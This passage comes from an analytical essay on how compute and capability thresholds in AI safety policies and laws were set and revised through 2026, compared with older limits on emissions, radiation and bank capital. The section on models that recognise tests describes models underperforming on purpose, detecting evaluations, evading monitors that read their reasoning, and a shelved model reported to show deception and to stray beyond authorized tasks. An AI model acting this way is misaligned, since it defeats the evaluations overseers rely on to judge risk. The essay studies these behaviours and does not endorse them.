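The European Commission explained its figure more directly, saying that 10^25 captured the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Gemini, whose abilities nobody understood well enough. The bargaining in Europe was mostly about whether to have binding rules for such models at all. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. They presumably found it easier to accept a threshold that caught the best models of two American companies and none released by a European company, although this doesn't prove that anyone chose the threshold for that reason.

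President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before any released model was known to have crossed its main threshold. Grok 3, probably one of the first to do so, came out four weeks later. The European duties began to apply in August 2025, with the threshold still at 10^25. By then Epoch had counted more than 30 models above it. The EU threshold works like a presumptive drink-driving law, because a developer whose model exceeds it may still try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also change the figure without a new law.

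State lawmakers kept using the American threshold of 10^26 operations. A California bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing among other things that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. Developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework and explain its capability thresholds if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26. These laws use the compute threshold mainly to determine which developers must write capability thresholds, which is a sensible use for a measure that is easy to check but only loosely related to harm.

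A fixed amount of computation also changes its meaning over time. If computation for leading models grows 4.2-fold a year, the tenfold gap between the two figures equals only about 19 months of growth. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, then two years after a model is trained with 10^25 operations, a developer can match it with about an eighth as many. Under these trends, a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models and misses some that are as capable as those it was written for. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) were divided on compute thresholds. Some valued them because outsiders can verify them, while others thought that developers could game them and that the thresholds would soon be outdated. The experts widely agreed that training computation alone should not decide whether a model's risk is unacceptable.

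### Evidence, practice and bargaining

The companies chose which dangers to include partly on the basis of evidence. Anthropic's 2024 policy cites commissioned research, forecasters and specialists in each field, and Google DeepMind cites its own preliminary analyses. But the frameworks contain hardly any of this evidence, so readers can see why biological weapons are on the list but can't trace how the companies decided what level of help with them is too much.

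The influence of existing practice is easier to see. These companies all put their most serious thresholds above the models they were already selling. Anthropic judged that Claude 2 was below level 3 and that the next generation might reach it. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote of risks beyond those of present-day models. The Basel Committee also chose a ratio that most banks already met, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because a trigger for future dangers belongs above today's harmless models, even if the company setting it thinks only about safety. A company's initial threshold therefore reveals little about its motives, and it is more informative to see whether the company moves the threshold when a model gets close.

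Bargaining is the hardest to document. The 1988 negotiators faced opponents, and historians could later read the archives, but a company that writes its own threshold debates it mostly internally and in private. The two versions of Anthropic's policy show one trace of outside pressure. In 2023 Anthropic measured a model's risk against a world without other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that a rival's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. The 2024 version added a footnote saying that if a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its model would add little to the total risk, and it would press the US government to regulate.

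## Capability thresholds in use, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic released a model, Claude Opus 4, that it could not confidently place below one of its own capability thresholds.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's 2024 policy set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below this threshold. But the model had shown some improvement on test tasks related to biological weapons, so Anthropic began preparing stronger safeguards before it knew whether it would need them. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any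 model they had tried.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the safeguards that the threshold calls for, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It had not determined that the model had done so, and it kept the option of removing the safeguards if further tests were reassuring. Anthropic presented this as a precaution, but by its own summary, the policy required the stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. The policy therefore put the burden of proof on the developer, as the 1970 exhaust law had put it on carmakers.

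The safeguards allowed the release to go ahead. Separate AI models called classifiers checked prompts and Claude's answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of harmful content, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic aimed them at universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences, because someone building a weapon would need help with many steps over a long period. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. One limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, which would slow the theft of a file as large as the weights.

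On 14 May, shortly before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet. The standard had excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision excluded other sophisticated insiders too. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. That is plausible, but the change loosened a requirement just as it was about to apply for the first time.

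In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguard classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's 186-page report. Outsiders could hardly have spotted the gap, which matters because a threshold protects people only through the response it triggers.

### What an uplift trial can settle

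Testers can check a model against this kind of threshold with an uplift trial, which measures uplift, or how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. One group works with the model, a control group has only the internet, and experts grade both groups' plans.

Suppose a trial has ten people in each group. The control group averages 30 points out of 100, the group using the model averages 60, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20. The measured uplift is 60/30, or 2, but with so few people the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.2. If the threshold is 3, the best estimate is well below it, but the tester can't rule out an uplift above it. Halving the uncertainty would take roughly four times as many people. Even a careful tester can easily end up unable to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic was with Claude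 Opus 4.

The pass mark needs a derivation of its own. Let N be the number of people who would attempt an attack in a year, p the chance that each succeeds without the model, D the damage from a success, and U the uplift. If the model multiplies the chance of success by U, then

extra expected harm = N × p × D × (U − 1).

A company that knows how much extra harm it will accept can solve this for U. The answer depends heavily on guesses. For example, if an estimate of N leads to a pass mark of 3, doubling N lowers it to 2. The answer also relies on the large assumption that a higher score on a written plan means a higher chance of success. Anthropic lists the number of potential attackers among its uncertainties about this threat, and withholds the details of its scenarios to avoid encouraging anyone.

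### "High" capability and explicit rates

In July 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web. It was the first product OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though the company said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI had rewritten its framework that April. It stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, leaving that risk to its other policies, and kept only the "High" and "Critical" levels. Under the 2023 version, a model was "high" if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of CBRN threat. In a comparison of eight companies' policies, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, summarizes OpenAI's new "High" level as covering existing kinds of threat and "Critical" as covering qualitatively new ones.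 Helping experts develop new threats therefore moved from "High" to "Critical", which loosened that part of the threshold. The difference may be small in practice, since a model that could help experts in this way would probably also help novices with known threats, and so still reach "High".

xAI chose explicit numbers. Its policy of August 2025 requires its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on an internal test that it developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. The policy also requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure.

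These rates are easy to check, but they measure how a model behaves with its safeguards on, which is weak evidence of what it can do. The 1-in-20 rate also protects less than it seems to if users can rephrase a question. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, a user would need 14 attempts for an even chance of an answer, and about 200 to collect ten answers. Attempts are not really independent, because a model may refuse some questions however the user phrases them. A model that lies in 49 percent of the MASK tests would pass. xAI seems very unlikely to have chosen that level by estimating harm, though it planned to add thresholds based on other tests. The Future of Life Institute found that neither rate was tied to a particular threat or to particular safeguards.

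It also found no public framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had promised in Seoul to publish one by early 2025.

### How the wording changed

The table compares earlier and later versions of several thresholds. The 2026 texts come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

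| Threshold and date of change | Earlier version | Later version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, new kinds of threat (April 2025) | "High" | "Critical" | Looser |
| Anthropic, weapons help for people with basic training (February 2026) | Any CBRN weapon | Chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Looser |
| Anthropic, weapons help for expert teams (May 2026) | "Significantly help" them cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Replace a scarce world-leading specialist; damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Mixed |
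| Anthropic, junior research work (February 2026) | Fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher | Dropped | Mostly looser |
| Anthropic, sabotage by a model (February 2026) | None | A model with enough access and skill that sabotage could plausibly lead to a catastrophe | Stricter |
| Anthropic, faster AI progress (February to July 2026) | Fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Double the pace without AI's help, with further acceleration likely | Mostly looser |

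Since May 2025, Anthropic had treated its best models as possibly over the threshold for people with basic training. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards when it rewrote that threshold, so the narrower wording had little immediate effect. The changelog contains no separate discussion of removing radiological and nuclear weapons from the threshold.

Anthropic said it changed the wording for expert teams because the new version would "better track the threat model of concern". The new text is more precise, describing a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists, in a world with only the AI models of 2023. Replacing such a person is a higher bar than significantly helping the team. But the new wording counts weapons that would do about as much damage as COVID-19, while the old wording counted only much worse ones.

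Anthropic dropped its threshold for junior research work when models were closest to it. On 10 February 2026, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy came into force without the threshold.

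The change was less serious than it looks. Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how a model might pursue its own goals and what the company had done about it. Anthropic had already promised such reports for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and version 3.0 required risk reports every three to six months regardless of what the models could do, so a duty that had depended on a threshold became routine. Still, the new text leaves the next AI research threshold much further away, and Anthropic wrote that it might be sensible to add earlier ones.

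Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, has two AI research thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a model reaches one if it speeds up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and the other if it can fully automate the work of an AI research team. The 2024 version gave the example of a threefold gain in the pace of algorithmic progress. Whether the newer wording is stricter depends on how much faster counts as "substantially". Google DeepMind also recommended security levels for its misuse thresholds, having left those levels undecided in 2024, and added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation.

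### Safeguards that depend on competitors

The largest change in version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was to what happens when a model crosses a threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0 splits the old commitment in two. One column of a table lists what Anthropic plans to do by itself, and another lists stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses and the others do not, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen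 but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix describes when Anthropic would still accept a delay. If it has or will soon have a model over the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor only adopts one better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

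Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic's requirements applied by default, but a footnote let it relax them if a competitor went ahead without safeguards. Now Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has good evidence about its competitors. It admits that it will often lack this evidence because the relevant models and safeguards are private, so the duty will probably apply very rarely. However, Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

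OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a clause closer to Anthropic's old footnote. It lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Meta includes the comparison with other developers in the threshold itself. Version 1.1 of its framework requires Meta to stop development when a model can "uniquely enable" a complete catastrophic scenario, so a model that adds nothing to what a rival's model already makes possible might never reach the threshold.

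The Frontier Model Forum describes a choice between a fixed baseline, such as the risk in a given year, and a marginal one, which counts only what a new model adds to the risk already present. A fixed baseline can handicap a careful company, while a marginal one can lead to "risk creep". If each new model is allowed to add 10 percent to the existing risk, five releases in a row can raise the total by 61 percent, even though each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small.

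Anthropic put some limits on this reasoning. If it goes ahead partly because others create the same risk, it must describe its competitors' position. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms.

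### Doubling the pace of AI progress

Anthropic's AI research threshold is the one that models seem to have come closest to in 2026. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, gives two ways to meet it. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Alternatively, the pace of AI progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires all of the following:

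- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- The pace is also twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

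As in the 2024 policy, doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In the new policy's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, so the threshold is an 81-fold gain in a year, not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity might not meet the threshold, because research also depends on computing power and has diminishing returns. In April, Anthropic had changed the text to rule out the reading that doubled productivity would be enough, and described the change as a clarification.

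The July revision also excluded cases where progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools only restore the old rate. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but the threshold is not met because nothing suggests that progress will keep accelerating. Anthropic explained that it wants to catch the start of AI systems rapidly improving their successors, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". The reasoning is sound, but the company made the change a week before the cut-off date for its next risk report, in which it had to state whether the threshold had been met.

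### The August report

In the public version of that report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by "less than a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

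METR, the nonprofit that helped to invent these policies, read the private version. It had already reviewed the same part of the February report, and expected Anthropic to change the public text after that review (METR, 2026). This time it calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

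*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. The argument was therefore less about the facts than about how to report a figure so close to the threshold. The phrase "less than a factor of 2" matched the central estimate of 1.97 but implied more certainty than anyone had, because the estimates were far too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

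Anthropic's best task-based evaluations for automated research had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish levels of ability.

### METR's estimate

On the same day, METR published a broader study of Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They accepted no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

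The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

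METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 on the central estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the result. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to a further increase in pace over the next year. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the pace on messier work could be different.

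These figures do not show whether Anthropic had met its threshold, partly because "double," like the carmakers' 90 percent cut, depends on the baseline. The policy compares the current pace of progress with the fastest pace sustained over an extended period without significant help from AI. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused a speed-up in 2025. If that faster pace was, say, 1.3 times the earlier one and counts as the baseline, the threshold is 2.6 times the earlier pace.

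Readers also cannot check most of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is reasonable if faster AI progress is the danger, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word and on its freedom to disclose them.

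### Met by expectation

Anthropic announced its decision in the prospectus for its planned share sale. Zinner compared three versions of the document. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

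The day before, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a trigger that waits for the scores will go off late. A bank's reported capital lags in the same way, falling only after its loans have gone bad. But relying on expectations leaves outsiders with even less to check. METR was not free to share the forecasts it had seen, and the prospectus does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

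In response, the policy lists projects that Anthropic plans to carry out. They include ambitious research on security, some of which it had launched by April. Anthropic also plans to keep complete logs of its important AI development work and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, to test its models' motives systematically, and to find more jailbreaks than its outside testers do by attacking its own safeguards. Nothing on the list requires the company to slow down. Brinsa notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in September for the industry to slow down.

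Meeting the threshold also has two procedural consequences, but it is unclear whether they apply yet. When Anthropic has a model over the threshold, its policy requires outside review of heavily redacted risk reports and activates the competitor commitments. The commitment that applies when Anthropic is in the lead also takes effect if it is about to develop such a model. But the November decision was based on models Anthropic expects to build. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. When it updated its policy page on 2 December, version 3.4 was still the current text.

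### Models that recognize tests

Most thresholds depend on a model showing testers what it can do and how it normally behaves. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing", and gives this as a reason it cannot guarantee that it will keep meeting its own recommendations on sabotage.

Test recognition can greatly lower a measured rate. If a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes four tests in five, testers will measure 0.4 percent. A model could also hide an ability by deliberately failing, and so appear below a capability threshold. Volkswagen's cars passed laboratory emissions tests for a similar reason, because their software detected the tests, but engineers had written that software on purpose, and investigators could check the results by driving the cars on the road.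 Testers of AI models can try to make their tests more realistic or look for signs of recognition inside the model, but neither method is as reliable as a road test.

Misleading evaluations are already a practical problem. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic's policy therefore calls for outside reviewers who understand how evaluations can mislead, and for very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment.

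In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch the next month, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model reportedly showed more deception and had difficulty staying within authorized tasks. This is good evidence that internal standards can make a company give up a planned release. But the problem was the model's behavior, not its capability, so the case is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would hold back a well-behaved model that crossed a capability threshold.

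### Outside standards

Anthropic argues in its policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers must prove their systems are safe and whether the proof is good enough. Governments have started to move in this direction. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each serious risk, justify them and add safety margins. Most of the companies' thresholds are weak by that standard. The Future of Life Institute found that they were mainly descriptions in words, with no clear link to particular test results.

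Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor can check whether a company follows its policy, which would help with lapses such as the classifier gap, but that check would not show whether the policy's thresholds are in the right place.

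Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three bills in Congress that go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

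The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, comes closest to Anthropic's AI research threshold. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. None of the three was law by early December 2026, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, those 18 months would bring about as much progress as three years at the old rate.

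## What the history predicts for capability thresholds

The older cases, most of them American, suggest six predictions about how people choose and revise numeric thresholds. Nobody wrote these predictions down before the first frontier safety frameworks appeared in 2023, so a good fit with the AI record is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

| Prediction | AI record up to December 2026 |
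|---|---|
| First numbers follow what people can measure and what most developers already meet | Borne out for compute thresholds, only partly for capability thresholds |
| Numbers outlast their justifications | Borne out for laws, contradicted for company policies |
| Limits tighten after disasters or new evidence, and loosen when they bind and the costs are visible | Loosening borne out, tightening mostly untested |
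| Effort shifts to the test procedure | Borne out for disputes about measurement, untested for deliberate gaming |
| Triggers on lagging proxies fire late | Contradicted for biological weapons, unclear for AI research |
| Rivals bargain over equal treatment as much as over safety | Borne out |

### First numbers follow current practice

A rule-maker with little evidence of harm still needs a number that inspectors can check and that won't shut down most of an industry, and can find one in current practice. Rule-makers based their first thresholds on the exposures in good X-ray clinics, the air in factories and banks' existing capital ratios. The clearest exception is the 90 percent cut in exhaust pollutants, which no production car could meet in 1970. The radium limit is another, because it came from measurements of injured and uninjured people.

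Compute thresholds fit the prediction. Training computation is easy to count, and the American threshold of 10^26 operations was just above the amount used to train any model then on sale. Capability thresholds fit less well. Companies set them above their current models' capabilities, but they would do that for any threshold meant to warn of future dangers. Most companies also defined them in terms that nobody knew how to measure, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still describes the definitions as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

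The newest proposal follows the older pattern more closely. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens (the pieces of words or code it reads). Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

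OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be, according to a passage quoted in Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). That range comes from extending a trend, not from an estimate of harm. OpenAI followed up on 30 November with a call for shared limits, which also did not specify the first limit, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

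### Numbers that outlast their reasons

Once a number is in force, anyone who wants to change it usually has to supply the evidence, and a revision reopens the bargaining. This helps explain why the United States still has a radiation limit of 5 rem a year and many workplace limits from 1968. But limits do eventually change. Radiation limits for workers fell about 35-fold, from roughly 70 rem a year in 1925 to an international limit averaging 2 rem a year in 1990.

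Company thresholds have been far less durable than either. Anthropic's pass mark for autonomous tasks lasted 13 months. According to Anthropic's policy page, the company's policy had five versions in less than five months, from version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, to version 3.4 on 8 July. Older numbers lasted mainly because changing them required persuading outsiders, and a company can revise its own policy without doing that.

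Laws are harder to amend, and their compute thresholds are already becoming outdated. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that these rules assume developers improve models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

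Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has since disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. These include models that advanced the state of the art, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This is plausible because better algorithms have quickly reduced the computation needed for a given ability.

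The California and New York laws that rely on this figure may miss some of the world's most capable models, depending on how the separate stages of training are counted. A developer could still fall under the law because of another, larger model, so the practical damage may be small for now.

### Tightening and loosening

Regulators have tightened limits after disasters showed whom a loose limit had harmed, and delayed or loosened them when the economic costs became visible. They cut the vinyl chloride limit after workers died of liver cancer, and raised capital requirements after the 2008 crisis. They delayed the exhaust limits when car factories seemed at risk, and lowered some capital requirements in 2025 in the hope of growth.

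There are many exceptions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept its 5 rem limit after the estimated risk quadrupled, and Congress has added no new triggers since Silicon Valley Bank failed. Loosening can also be temporary. Carmakers eventually met all three of the 1970 figures.

The best evidence of loosening in AI is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the most significant revision of the policy so far. Firstpost reported that the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It had also become clearer what keeping the old promise would require. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national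 security agencies.

Anthropic could have nominally kept the promise by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, appreciated the honesty but thought the company was giving up on hard commitments. Both points are fair. Anthropic was right to retreat openly rather than hide it, but the retreat still supports the prediction.

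Revisions can also make a policy stricter. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, though no disaster had forced it to.

Tightening is harder to judge because no AI catastrophe has occurred. The nearest thing to a test came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI responded with stronger monitoring, which adds about 20 percent to its use of computing power, and began rewriting its framework, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable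 models to work on safety and security. This response fits the prediction, but it concerns safeguards, which a company can strengthen while still raising the threshold.

### Arguments about the test

When a measurement is easier to change than the thing it measures, people will put some of their effort into changing the measurement. Volkswagen's emissions software and banks' optimistic risk weights are examples. The prediction has limits, because American cars did become much cleaner and banks did raise a lot of capital after 2008.

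There is no public evidence that an AI company has rigged a capability test to stay below a threshold, but people already disagree about measurement. David Manheim pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 70. If the first splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 130, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. A rule that stops models with a loss per token below 0.60 would stop only the second. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem, but developers would also have to agree on which text to use. OpenAI's figures come from its internal source code, which outsiders can't use to check their own models.

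Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan compares several OpenAI models, whose figures appear in a Chinese news report, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026).

| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index of overall ability |
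|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also expects developers to find ways to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. If the limit covered only pretraining, they would put more work into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce a model that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and evidence suggests that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

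Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the danger but harder to measure, and Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about how to report the third.

### Early and late triggers

Some proxies change only after the danger has grown. Bank capital is the clearest example, though capital triggers did lead supervisors to close hopeless banks sooner.

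AI developers have so far avoided much of this delay for biological weapons by acting while still uncertain. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both applied stronger safeguards without conclusive evidence that a model had crossed a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers that year had early warnings or could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed one. Anthropic did encounter the delay when it supported an extensive laboratory trial of biological risk. It found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

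It is less clear whether Anthropic declared the AI research threshold met too early or too late. The declaration, made in November, looks early because it was based on future models. But METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, in which case the declaration came about four months late.

Acting early has also been a fairly small burden. Anthropic put its safeguards for biological weapons in place "at reasonable costs", and its response to the AI research threshold did not require it to slow down. If crossing a threshold meant halting a profitable product for a year, a company would have a strong reason to wait for better evidence. No public case has yet tested the prediction under those conditions.

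### Equal treatment

A company that accepts a strict limit alone may lose business to one that doesn't, so it will care a great deal whether its rivals face the same rule. In the 1980s, American banks complained about foreign competition, and US officials then pressed Japan to accept a common capital ratio. Sweden is a counterexample, since it later required its large banks to hold far more capital than the international minimum.

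The safety policies of the three leading developers now refer to competitors. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem". Google DeepMind writes that its framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection, and OpenAI considers how much risk its model adds to what others have already created.

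Pachocki's proposal has turned this concern into something like a negotiation. OpenAI argues that a developer can lose ground to competitors if it alone holds back. A limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the threshold than OpenAI's, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to object. Kaplan's arguments are sound regardless of that motive, and he replied with Anthropic's loss figures, which companies rarely publish. The disagreement resembles the 1988 dispute over what counted as bank capital.

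### Differences from the older cases

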